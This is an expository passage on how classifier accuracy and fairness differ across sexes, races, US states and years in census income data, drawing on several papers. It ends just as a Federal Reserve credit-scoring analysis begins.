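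Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, report separate error rates for men and women from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The model missed 38.8% of the men and 44.8% of the women who earned more than $50,000. Among people who didn't earn that much, it wrongly predicted that 11.1% of the men and 3.3% of the women did. The figures below combine these error rates with the base rates in the 32,561 records used in the paper.

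| Out of 1,000 people of each sex | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Earned more than $50,000 | 306 | 109 |
| High earners the model finds | 187 | 60 |
| High earners the model misses | 119 | 49 |
| Others the model wrongly marks as high earners | 77 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 92% |

The forest is 12 points more accurate for women, yet it is more likely to miss a high-earning woman than a high-earning man. Chen and colleagues put the accuracy gap at 8.5 points, give or take 6.9. The difference in miss rates is largest among executives and managers, where the forest missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain more of the variation in managers' pay for men than for women. If so, a more detailed list of managerial jobs might help.

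A low base rate can by itself raise a group's miss rate, as in the admissions example, so a higher miss rate for women doesn't prove that the model treats their records wrongly. Chen and colleagues found the forest well calibrated for both sexes. Its Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, also suggest that it predicts about equally well for both. The scores were 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women, and lower is better. Predicting the base rate for everyone would score about 0.21 for men and 0.10 for women, so the forest improves on that by roughly two-fifths for each sex.

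Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, split Adult by race and income into six groups, such as "Black, above $50,000". In a group of high earners, accuracy is the share that the model identifies as such. After ordinary training, a small neural network averaged 55% accuracy across the six groups and 8% in the worst. Predicting that nobody earns above $50,000 would be right for about 76% of the people in this version of the data, but it would average 50% across the groups, with 100% in three and 0% in the other three. The network's average was hardly better. This is partly due to the experiment itself, because the training data had an artificial mix of education levels. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' forest found more than half of the high earners of either sex.

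When the training data contain no women, the miss rate can mislead too. Suppose that, among people with the same recorded features, a smaller share of women than men earn more than $50,000. A model trained on men would overestimate women's chances of earning that much, so it would wrongly label more women as high earners and miss fewer of the real ones. Someone who checked only the miss rate would think the model had improved. Checking calibration for women, or comparing the model with one trained on women, would reveal the problem.

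### Training on men alone

Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) made most of that comparison in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*. They used 2018 California records from ACS Income, a newer census task with the same $50,000 cutoff. They trained boosted trees on sets of about 44,000 people with varying shares of men, then tested each model on both sexes.

| Men in the training data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
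|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| 90% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 80.3% |
| 70% | 76.7% | 80.3% |
| 60% | 75.9% | 80.2% |

Classifiers trained only on men were about 1.5 percentage points less accurate for women than classifiers trained on data that was 40% women. Including 10% women recovered most of that loss, and going above 20% brought no further gain. Accuracy typically varied by 0.5 to 1 point between repeated runs, so the loss is visible on average but small for any single model.

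The results for men are more surprising. Accuracy for men fell by 3 points as their share of the training data dropped from 100% to 60%, even though 60% still left about 26,000 men to learn from. Relation shift is a plausible cause, since the features may relate to income differently for men and women, and a single model fitted to both may fit men less well. But the standard version of the task includes sex as a feature, and a flexible enough model could use it to learn a separate relation for each group.

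When the training data include only men, the model is almost equally accurate for men and women. An auditor looking for an accuracy gap would therefore find nothing wrong with the only model in the table trained without women. Juarez and colleagues tested an auditor who suspects underrepresentation whenever accuracy differs enough between groups. The AUROC was 0.61 for detecting the men-only model, not far above guessing, and 0.11 for the model trained on 90% men, much worse than guessing. They attribute these results to the models usually being more accurate for women, the underrepresented group.

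Their own audit works better. The auditor trains comparison models on balanced data, then trains a second classifier to distinguish the suspect model from them by each model's accuracy on batches of people. If this classifier does much better on one sex than on the other, the auditor suspects that the suspect model's training data were unbalanced. The AUROC was 0.99 for the men-only model and 0.90 for the one trained on 90% men.

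Exclusion did far more harm in another of their experiments, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. A model trained only on white patients had a mean squared error of 1.15 for white patients and 6.77 for Asian patients. When a tenth of the records came from Asian patients, the error for Asian patients fell to 1.52. The suitable dose depends on a patient's race, so white patients' records lacked information needed to predict doses for Asian patients. In the income data, men's records seem to contain most of the information a model needs to classify women. Other researchers have trained models on only the men in Adult, but to test whether uncertainty scores flag mistakes about women, not to measure how many mistakes there are.

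### A formula for the value of a group's own records

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, looked for a general rule. On the Adult dataset, they kept the training set at 10,771 people (the number of women available for training) and varied the share of women from 0% to 100%. They left out sex and the categories "husband" and "wife", which reveal it. For each mix, they trained random forests on ten random samples.

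They propose that a model's error on group $g$ is roughly

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{a_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}} + \frac{b_g}{n^{\,q_g}} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training records from the group and $n$ is the number from everyone. The first term is the error that only the group's own records can reduce. The second shrinks as records arrive from any group. The floor, δ, remains however much data there is. The constants a and b set the size of the two shrinking terms, and the exponents p and q set how quickly they fall: with an exponent of 0.5, four times as many records halve the term.

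A simple case shows where the two shrinking terms come from. Suppose income depends on schooling and hours in the same way for both sexes, but women's incomes are lower by a fixed amount. Men's records help to estimate the effects of schooling and hours, which are shared. Only women's records can show the fixed amount. For a linear model of this kind with $d$ features and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Rolf and colleagues prove that the expected squared error for women is about

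$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n_g} + O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)\right)$$

The last part means a quantity roughly proportional to $d/n$. With data on 100 women, uncertainty about the fixed amount adds only 1% to the unavoidable error. A model trained without data on women would have no estimate of that amount.

They fitted the general formula to the results for Adult, using only training sets with at least 50 people from the group in question.

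| | a | p | b | q | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Men | 0.066 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Rolf and colleagues write a and b as σ² and τ². They label these estimates σ and τ, but the numbers give realistic errors only if they are already squared. (Squaring them again would put women's error below 1%.) Read that way, and with the total fixed at 10,771, they give these error rates:

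| Training records from the group itself | Error for women | Error for men |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.4% | 19.4% |
| 500 | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| Half of the total | 6.9% | 17.5% |
| All of the total | 6.8% | 17.4% |

Going from 50 women in the training set to only women lowers women's error by 0.7 points. Always answering "no" gives an error of 10.9% for women, so this reduction is about a sixth of the improvement that a model trained on women makes over that baseline. The same change for men lowers their error by 2 points.

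Training on men's records also reduces the error for women. With 500 men and 500 women in the training data, the formula gives an error of 7.7% for women. Adding 10,000 men lowers it to 7.2%, and adding 10,000 women instead lowers it to 6.8%, so the men's records give about 60% of the improvement that the women's records do.

These fits can't be used to estimate the error for an unseen group, because the first term grows without bound as $n_g$ approaches zero. The individual estimates are also uncertain. With an exponent of 0.018, ten times as many women reduce the first term by only 4%, so the term is nearly constant and the fitting procedure can't separate it from the floor. The estimated floor of zero for women has a standard deviation of 5 points, and it doesn't mean that women's incomes are perfectly predictable. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the estimates too literally.

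The effect of having few records also depends on the features. When Rolf and colleagues added sex, "husband" and "wife" back, the fitted drop in performance from having 50 records instead of half the total grew from 0.6 to 1.0 points for women and from 1.8 to 3.2 for men. The forest can then learn rules specific to one sex, but it has only a few people to learn them from. Race adds very little by comparison. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, giving boosted trees a white or non-white label raised overall accuracy from 87.47% to 87.49%.

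The formula also suggests how to divide a fixed budget of records. At the best mix, one more record from either group must reduce the overall error by the same amount. If both groups have the same exponent $p$, this gives group $g$ a share of

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g\,a_g)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_{h}(\gamma_h\,a_h)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

where γ is the group's share of the population. With $p = 1$ and the same $a$ for both groups, a minority that is 10% of the population should supply 25% of the records. That mix minimizes the error for the whole population, without giving the minority any extra importance, because early records from a small group are worth more than late records from a large one. On Adult the two fitted exponents differ more than tenfold, so the rule doesn't apply directly. In practice the overall error changed little across a wide range of mixes, and giving more weight to the scarcer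 sex during training made little difference.

Nobody has a reliable way to predict from the group alone how much its share of the training data will matter. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%, keeping the total fixed, for models that read chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Leaving older patients out of the training data did not reduce performance on their X-rays, but leaving out skin images from one source reduced performance on those images by almost 10 points. Three common explanations failed to predict which subgroups would suffer: how rare the subgroup was in earlier training, how badly the model did on it to begin with, and how uneven its outcomes were. Alloula and colleagues also tried power-law formulas like Rolf and colleagues', but small changes in the data altered the fits too much.

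Alloula and colleagues offer an explanation based on representations, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts cases before classifying them. If two subgroups with the same outcome have similar representations, a rule learned from one will work for the other, but if the representations are far apart, the model needs examples from both. They prove a version of this for models in which only the last layer is retrained, and they found that the distance between representations correlated with how much a subgroup's share of the training data mattered. This could explain the income results, because many men and women have similar records once the features that reveal sex are removed. But Alloula and colleagues did not test census data, and a rule learned from men can still fail for women if the same record implies different incomes for the two groups.

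### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues ask the related question of whether more data will close the gap when one group has more errors than another. They split each group's error into three parts, each with a different remedy.

Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample. For a person with given features, the main prediction is the one that most of these models make. The optimal prediction is the one that would be right most often if the true chances were known. Then:

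- **Noise** is how often the outcome differs from the optimal prediction. It is the aleatoric part of the error, and only new features can reduce it.
- **Bias** is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 if they agree. A different kind of model may remove it.
- **Variance** is how often a single trained model disagrees with the main prediction. Collecting more records reduces it.

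For yes-or-no predictions the three don't simply add up. Write $c$ for the share of the trained models that make the optimal prediction. The expected error for that person is

$$(2c - 1)\times\text{noise} + \text{bias} \pm \text{variance}$$

with a plus sign if the main prediction is optimal and a minus sign if it isn't.

In the entrance-test example, 70% of the middle scorers pass, so noise is 0.3. If 80% of the trained models predict a pass, bias is 0, variance is 0.2 and the expected error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2, or 38%. If 80% predict failure instead, bias is 1, variance is still 0.2 and the expected error is −0.6 × 0.3 + 1 − 0.2, or 62%. Variance lowers the error in the second case because a model that departs from the usual prediction is right more often than the others. A group's error is the sum of these parts, each averaged over the people in the group, and the gap between two groups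 is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

On Adult, more data narrowed the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) but not the gap in their false positive rates. The false negative gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Chen and colleagues extended the fitted curves to unlimited data and estimated that a gap of 4 points would remain, compared with 6 in the full dataset. For false positive rates they estimated 8 points, about the same as the forest's existing gap. A developer who saw the false negative gap at 1,000 records would therefore do better to collect more data than to sacrifice accuracy for fairness, but extra records of the same kind would do almost nothing to reduce the false positive gap.

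Much of the remaining error may be noise. One estimate, based on how often people with very similar records have different outcomes, puts noise between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. The forest's error rates, about 20% for men and 8% for women, are just above those ranges, so if this estimate is right, there is little room for improvement without new features. But another method puts noise at no more than 4% for men and 3% for women, and a third puts it at no more than 29% and 13%. The estimates differ widely, and the safest finding is that all three upper limits are higher for men.

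Even that is partly due to the cutoff. A person's noise is the smaller of their chances of "yes" and "no", so a group's average noise can't exceed its base rate, which is 11% for women in Adult.

This analysis assumes that new records come from the same mix of people as the old ones. If a model is trained only on men, more records remove its variance, but its predictions converge to the best ones for men. The model is biased for women wherever the best predictions for them are different. Data from women would help, provided the model can also treat the two sexes differently. Training a separate model for each sex allows this, but in preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, separate models made more errors for both sexes because neither model could learn from the other group's records.

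### The $50,000 cutoff

Ding and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using Adult. Its documentation is thin, its records are old and some of its categories are out of date. Their main objection is to the income cutoff of $50,000. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and the cutoff was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Almost nine in ten women and Black people in the data therefore fall below the cutoff, and models are more accurate for them than for everyone else. In most applications where researchers worry about disadvantaged groups, models are less accurate for those groups.

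Adult records only whether a person's income was above $50,000, so testing another cutoff required the original survey data. Ding and colleagues searched the census files for variables that matched Adult's columns and found exact matches for 13 of the 15. Their reconstruction has 49,531 records with actual incomes. They then varied the cutoff from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new model for each value.

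Accuracy changed substantially with the income cutoff, and so did the gaps between men and women in the share predicted to be high earners and in the share of actual high earners the model identified. The effects of methods for making models fairer also depended on the cutoff. Requiring the model to predict high income for equal shares of men and women reduced accuracy much more with a cutoff near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, so a paper that tested such a method only on Adult, which uses the $50,000 cutoff, would have made the loss of accuracy look smaller than it often is. With high cutoffs, there were so few high-earning women that the estimates were too imprecise to compare methods.

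The same objection applies to the curves that Rolf and colleagues fitted. Always answering "no" for women gives an error of 11%, so their error could hardly rise far above 7%. With a cutoff near the median, error could rise much further, making the effect of a shortage of women's records easier to see. Ding and colleagues built ACS Income as a replacement, with $50,000 still the standard cutoff but others available. Incomes have risen since 1994, so always answering "no" is right only 63% of the time in the 2018 national data.

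## Census income: learning from one state or year and predicting for another

The Adult dataset is a national sample from a single survey, so researchers can split it by sex or race but not by place or year. ACS Income, which Ding and colleagues built to replace it, can be split by both state and year. A developer can train a model on data from one state, use it in another, and check its predictions against the incomes people there reported.

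### How the tasks are built

The American Community Survey goes to about 3.5 million US households each year, and federal law requires them to answer. The Census Bureau publishes a sample of individual responses, with only coarse information about where each person lives. Ding and colleagues released a Python package, folktables, that turns these files into five yes-or-no prediction tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000, had a job, had public health insurance, lived at the same address a year earlier, or commuted for more than 20 minutes. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico.

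The income task covers people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week in the past year and had an income of at least $100. Its ten features include age, schooling, occupation, place of birth, weekly working hours, sex and race, but not state of residence. On the 1.6 million records for 2018, logistic regression is right 77.1% of the time and boosted trees 79.7%.

States make useful test populations because they differ in both who lives there and what people earn. The figures below come from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a set of test cases called WhyShift.

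| | California | Massachusetts | South Dakota | Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 195,665 | 40,114 | 4,899 | 9,071 |
| Women | 47% | 50% | 48% | 47% |
| Recorded as not white | 38% | 18% | 10% | 34% |
| Earned more than $50,000 | 41% | 47% | 27% | 11% |

Puerto Rico is closer to California in sex and race than either of the other two states, but its incomes are by far the furthest from California's. Someone who compared only demographics would have picked Puerto Rico as the safest place to reuse a model trained on Californian data.

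### Moving a model to another state

Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on data from California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each model in the other states. They also measured the racial gap, the share of white people the model predicted to be high earners minus the share of Black people it predicted to be. Both accuracy and the gap varied a lot from state to state, and either could go up or down.

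They then adjusted the models to satisfy demographic parity in the state they were trained on, using a different cutoff for each racial group. In other states the adjusted models often no longer satisfied it. This makes sense, because the cutoffs are tuned to each group's scores in one state. Suppose cutoffs of 0.5 for white people and 0.4 for Black people classify 30% of each group in Texas as high earners. If Black workers in another state are older and better educated than those in Texas, a larger share of them will score above 0.4, and the two groups' shares will no longer be equal.

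The accuracy lost through the adjustment also varied, from less than one point in some states to close to five in others, so a trial in one state is a poor guide to the loss in another.

Separate models for each state were right 82.8% of the time overall, compared with 81.7% for a single national model, and were still one point more accurate after the adjustment for demographic parity. Each state model was trained on far fewer records, so their higher accuracy suggests that the same features are associated with different chances of a high income in different states. The national model can't account for this because state isn't one of its inputs. Separate models for men and women, by contrast, made more errors in the preliminary tests on Adult.

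### California to Puerto Rico, step by step

Liu and colleagues trained boosted trees on 20,000 Californian records and used the model in Puerto Rico. According to the first version of their paper, accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, a drop of 10.3 points. (A chart in the conference version has 81.4% and 71.8%, but gives the same drop.)

To find out why, they used the method of Cai and colleagues for comparing people whose features are common in both places. They first trained a second classifier to tell Californian records from Puerto Rican ones. If there are equal numbers of each, every Californian record gets a weight proportional to its estimated chance of being Puerto Rican, and every Puerto Rican record gets a weight proportional to its estimated chance of being Californian. A kind of person found in only one place gets a weight near zero. After weighting, both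 sets of records have the same mix of features, which we call the shared population $S$.

With California as A and Puerto Rico as B, the increase in error splits into three parts:

$$R_B - R_A = \big(E_S[r_A] - R_A\big) + E_S[r_B - r_A] + \big(R_B - E_S[r_B]\big)$$

Here $E_S$ means the average over the shared population. The middle part is the relation term, measured on that population. The outer two parts add up to the covariate term. They measure how performance changes as the mix of people shifts from California's to the shared mix, and then to Puerto Rico's.

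Relation shift accounted for 89% of the drop, or about 9.2 points, and covariate shift for the other 1.1 or so. Giving more weight to Californians who resemble Puerto Ricans would therefore fix very little, because similar people earn different wages in the two places.

Only 10.6% of the people in the Puerto Rican data earned more than $50,000, so a program that always answers "no" is right 89.4% of the time. The Californian model's accuracy, 71.4%, is 18 points lower. It could have missed at most 10.6 high earners per 100 people, so most of its 28.6 errors per 100, at least 18, must have come from wrongly marking people as high earners.

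Liu and colleagues next looked for the people whose predicted income differs most between the two places. They used the weighted records to fit one income model to each place, then fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two models differ. The tree identified women aged 31 and over with a college education and a full-time job in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

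Jobs like these depend on communication, so the researchers suspected that language contributed to the drop in accuracy. When they added each person's English proficiency from the survey as a feature, the drop shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, and 79.7% of predictions in Puerto Rico were correct.

The study's most quoted result needs careful interpretation. A model trained in California can learn that people who speak little English rarely earn much. In Puerto Rico, where most people mainly speak Spanish, the new feature lowers the predictions for a large part of the population. That would correct the overprediction even if language had nothing to do with why wages are low there, because the feature partly works as a label for living in Puerto Rico. The improved model is still about 10 points less accurate than always predicting "no". Liu and colleagues present the exercise as an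 illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

The same feature made no significant difference when the Californian model was applied to South Dakota, so the information missing from the Californian records about that state isn't about English. Accuracy dropped by 9.9 points in South Dakota, and relation shift accounted for 65% of the drop.

Cai and colleagues deliberately omitted education, which tends to be higher in Maryland, from their employment model for West Virginia and Maryland. Their method attributed much of the loss to relation shift. A difference that counts as relation shift may therefore count as covariate shift when a missing feature is added to the data.

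### Places compared with demographic groups

California and Puerto Rico are an extreme pair, but the pattern is common. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of training and test populations, mostly pairs of states on three of the census tasks, with some from traffic data and some pairs of years. In 87% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, relation shift accounted for more than half of the drop.

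They also measured how much a model loses by learning from the wrong population, using what they call relative regret:

$$\text{relative regret} = \frac{\text{error in B of the best model for A}}{\text{lowest error any such model achieves in B}} - 1$$

This comparison is close to the one that matters for an unseen group, because both models are tested on the same people. In Puerto Rico, the Californian model has an error of 28.6%, while always answering "no" has an error of 10.6%, so the regret is at least 170%.

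Regret was small when Liu and colleagues trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women in Adult. They found the same in ACS Income and three other datasets that fairness researchers often use. This fits the Californian experiment, in which training only on men's records lowered accuracy for women by about 1.5 points. Men and women in one state face the same employers, prices and wage levels, which may differ between states. Regret here counts only wrong yes-or-no predictions, not errors in the predicted probabilities.

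Other researchers have found the same differences between states. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) trained an income model in New York and used it to give each person in South Dakota a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one 80% of the time. The sets contained the right answer less often than that. Correcting for covariate shift reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it, as one would expect if relation shift caused part of it.

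Adding training records can make predictions worse. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) added records from Puerto Rico to a small Californian training set for predicting the size of people's incomes. When the model gave every record equal weight, the added records made predictions substantially worse for most states, because those states are more like California than Puerto Rico. On Adult, by comparison, adding men's records improved predictions for women more than half as much as adding the same number of women's records.

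### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy away?

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They assembled 15 prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy, each with a population held out of training, and tested 19 types of model. Accuracy on the training population had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on the held-out population. Training-population accuracy alone would then explain about two-thirds of the variation in held-out accuracy. Together with the change in base rate between the two populations, it explained 99%.

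The results largely support choosing the model that is most accurate on the training population, even for use on an unseen one. No type of model consistently beat well-tuned standard ones, and methods designed to be robust across populations narrowed the accuracy gap between the training population and the new one only by losing accuracy on the training population.

The 99% figure is less useful as a forecast, because it requires the base rate in the new population, which nobody knows when the group is unseen. It also doesn't show that base rates cause the losses. Puerto Rico's base rate is 30 points below California's largely because the same job and schooling bring in less money there, so the difference in base rates is largely a result of relation shift. Methods that correct for label shift, the kind of shift in the flu example, did not remove the link between base rates and losses.

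Liu and colleagues found that the correlation can be much weaker within a single task. They tested 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, and accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. When they created an artificial covariate shift by training mostly on younger Californians and testing mostly on older ones, accuracy on the first group explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the second. The weak result for Puerto Rico is compatible with the strong overall trend that Gardner and colleagues found, because they pooled 15 tasks, some of which are much harder than others in both the original and the new population. A developer choosing a model has to compare models within a single task, as Liu and colleagues did.

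The gaps themselves ranged widely:

| Prediction | Populations differ by | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |
| Unemployment | Education | −1.3 |
| Food stamps | Region | −2.4 |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | −14.5 |
| Next answer correct in an online tutor | School | −34.5 |

Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so the table can't show how often a model performs just as well on a new population. Part of the 14.5-point gap for disabled people may remain even for a model trained on data from disabled people.

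Gardner and colleagues held out New England for the income task, and the 1.3-point loss there could fall mostly on a few people, like the small drop in the hospital example. Work on images suggests that this is a real danger. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models per dataset, typically on data with a 90% majority and a 10% minority, and plotted accuracy on the majority against accuracy on the minority. The points followed a curve rather than a straight line. When the training data contained a misleading shortcut, such as cats appearing mostly indoors, models along part of the curve consistently did worse on the minority as they did better on the majority. If a new model gains 2 points on the majority and loses 5 on the minority, its accuracy on the 90/10 mix still rises by 1.3 points, so a developer would choose it. Nobody seems to have run this test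 on the census tasks.

### From 2014 to 2018

Populations differ less between years than between states. Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly while the racial gap in predictions stayed almost constant, as was also the case for models they had adjusted for demographic parity.

A likely explanation is that wages rose while the cutoff stayed at $50,000. Each year, more people with a given job and schooling earned more than that, so the old predictions became too low. But a fixed model's prediction for the same features is the same in any year, so its racial gap can change only if the features of white or Black workers change, and four years is a short time for that. The stable gap is therefore not evidence that the model stayed fair in other respects.

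In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) looked at men and women in single states. They trained models on 2014 data from California, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington and applied each to 2018 data from the same state. They present the result as an example of how accuracy can fall while the gap between the sexes grows. The two studies' results may differ because a national average can hide changes within states, or because the features of men and women changed more than those of white and Black people.

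Their main contribution is a limit on how far such a gap can grow. Let $\beta_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the model marks as high earners at home. Let $\omega_g(x)$ be the number of times more common the features $x$ are for that group in the new population than at home. The group's new share is then the home average of the prediction multiplied by $\omega_g$. Since $\omega_g$ averages 1, the change in the share equals the covariance between the prediction and $\omega_g$, and a covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. Adding up the largest possible changes for both groups gives

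$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; \text{old gap} + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\mathrm{Var}(\omega_g)}$$

Suppose a model marks 40% of men and 25% of women as high earners, and $\omega$ has a standard deviation of 0.2 for both groups, meaning that a typical combination of features becomes about a fifth more or less common. The men's share can then change by at most 9.8 percentage points and the women's by at most 8.7, so the gap could grow from 15 points to about 33.

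Chen and colleagues state this result for covariate shift, but it doesn't involve outcomes, so it also holds under relation shift. In practice, the limit is useful only when one knows no more than roughly how different the new population might be. Anyone who has the new population's features for each group can run the model on them and count its predictions.

They derive a second limit for label shift, where the share of a group marked as high earners changes by the change in its base rate multiplied by the difference between the model's true positive rate and its false positive rate. If that difference is 0.55 for both sexes, and the base rate rises from 40% to 45% for men and from 25% to 29% for women, the shares rise by 2.75 and 2.2 points. The limit adds these together and allows the gap between the sexes to grow by 4.95 points, but it grows by only 0.55 points because both shares rise.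 The limit is looser for a more accurate model, because its two rates are further apart, and it allows no growth in the gap for a model that guesses at random, because its two rates are equal.

Chen and colleagues chose which limit to apply by testing which variables had shifted. Between states, race, sex, working hours and type of employer had shifted far more than income, so they used the covariate-shift limit on the gap, which was useful only for some choices of cutoff. Within a state over time, income had shifted more than any feature, so they used the label-shift limit. It was above the actual change in the gap between 2014 and 2018, and of the same order of magnitude.

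The first of those findings appears to conflict with WhyShift because the two studies measure different things. A test for shifted variables detects that South Dakota is much whiter than California, whether or not this affects predictions, while Liu and colleagues count only differences that cause errors. The finding about time also fits label shift poorly. If incomes change and the features hardly do, the same features must imply a different chance of a high income, which is relation shift. Changes over time are not always mainly relation shift, however. When Liu and colleagues applied a 2010 model of public insurance in New York to 2017 data, relation shift explained only 13% of a 6.4-point drop.

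### Explaining a shift before the outcomes are known

All the ways of splitting accuracy described above need outcomes from the new population. A bank or agency that has just started using a model somewhere new has only people's features and the model's predictions, and may notice that the average prediction has changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank J.P. Morgan, presents a way to explain such a change.

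The method describes a population by how its members answer the questions in a decision tree. Suppose a tree predicts a 60% chance of a high income for graduates who work full time, 30% for other graduates and 20% for everyone else. In the old state, half the people are graduates, and 80% of those work full time. In the new state, 30% are graduates, and 60% of those work full time. The average prediction falls from 37% to 28.4%.

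The part of the 8.6-point fall attributed to having fewer graduates depends on the order of the changes. It is 6.8 points if the share of graduates changes first and 5.6 if it changes second. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages these amounts over all orders. It assigns 6.2 points to the smaller share of graduates and 2.4 to shorter hours among graduates.

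For a model made of many trees, the method picks the tree whose questions explain the most, and for a neural network it grows a new one. Part is left unexplained because people who give the same answers to one tree's questions can still differ in other ways. Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 shifts between randomly chosen combinations of state and year, 50 for each of the five folktables tasks. With only seven questions per explanation, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model.

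That is an impressive result, but it concerns what a model predicts and doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. In Puerto Rico the method could explain why a Californian model's average prediction had changed. It could not detect the relation shift behind most of the errors, because that shift can't be seen in the features. *Explanation Shift* (2023), which detects when a model's predictions start to depend on different features, can't detect a relation shift either. For an income model trained on 2014 data from California, it rated California in 2018 the most similar population and Kansas the most different, even more so than Puerto Rico, mainly because of features such as place of birth.

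*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) attempts the harder task of estimating the share of people in one state who earn more than $50,000 using data from other states. It treats the census data as a stress test because the kind of shift between two states is not known in advance. Its estimates improved most on older methods for targets where those methods had been far off, such as Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee, and for pairs of states whose average features differed most. A reliable estimate of this kind could help check a model's predictions for an unseen population. For example, the Californian model marks at least 18% of people in Puerto Rico as high earners, so even a rough estimate of 11% for the true share would reveal the overprediction. But an estimate based on Californian incomes could be wrong for the same reason as the model, and detecting that error would require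 some income data from Puerto Rico.

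## A credit score re-estimated on white borrowers only

Training on men alone did women little harm in the Californian income data. Similarly, in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), re-estimating a credit score on white borrowers alone made almost no difference to Black borrowers. Congress had asked the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to study whether credit scores, which lenders use to judge how likely people are to fall behind on their debts, put minority groups at a disadvantage.

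Researchers could rarely study this question because federal law generally forbids lenders to record an applicant's race, except on mortgage applications. Federal Reserve staff instead matched credit records to the race, sex and date of birth that people had given the Social Security Administration.

### How the staff built the score

TransUnion, one of three national credit-reporting agencies, supplied the records of 301,536 anonymous people from June 2003 and December 2004. The staff used the earlier records to predict what happened over the next 18 months. They focused on the 232,467 people who had two commercial credit scores, TransRisk and VantageScore.

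A person counted as "bad" if any account fell at least 90 days behind or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or a charge-off (when the lender writes the debt off as a loss). A person counted as "good" if no more than one account fell behind, and by no more than 30 days. The staff excluded everyone in between from the fitting, which reduced the sample to 200,437 people, 28% of them bad.

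Federal Reserve staff sorted people by type of credit file, as developers of commercial credit scores do, and built a separate points table, or scorecard, for each type. They found that the mix of file types differed greatly between Black and white people.

| Type of file | Who has one | Share who went bad | Share of white people with this file | Share of Black people with this file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
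| Thin | People with two or fewer accounts | 34.8% | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| Clean | People with three or more accounts and no serious problem | 7.4% | 64.5% | 23.9% |
| Major-derogatory | People with three or more accounts and a serious delinquency, collection or public record such as a bankruptcy | 64.7% | 28.6% | 62.6% |

TransUnion's data included 312 characteristics of each file, such as the number of accounts or the time since the last late payment. An algorithm cut each characteristic into ranges. It tried every possible cut and chose the one that best predicted performance, but kept it only if people on either side performed significantly differently and the trend ran in one direction. It then added characteristics to each scorecard one at a time, each time choosing the one that best separated good people from bad. The measure of separation was

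$$D = \frac{(\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}})^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma^2_{\text{good}} + \sigma^2_{\text{bad}})}$$

where μ is the mean score and σ² the variance of the scores. The algorithm stopped when the next characteristic would raise D by less than 0.75%. In all, it selected 19 of the 312.

A regression gave each range a number of points, and a person's score was the sum of their points. On a scale where 1,000 points means a person is certain to be good, five or more serious debts or public records lowered the score of someone with a thin file by 425 points. The staff then converted the scores to ranks from 0 to 100, with 50 as the median.

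They measured predictive power with the KS (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) statistic, which is the largest difference, across all cutoffs, between the percentage of bad people who score below the cutoff and the percentage of good people who do. The model's KS was 73, about as good as commercial scores. For example, a model would have a KS of 73 if the difference were largest at a cutoff with 85% of bad people and 12% of good people below it.

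### Fitting the model to white people

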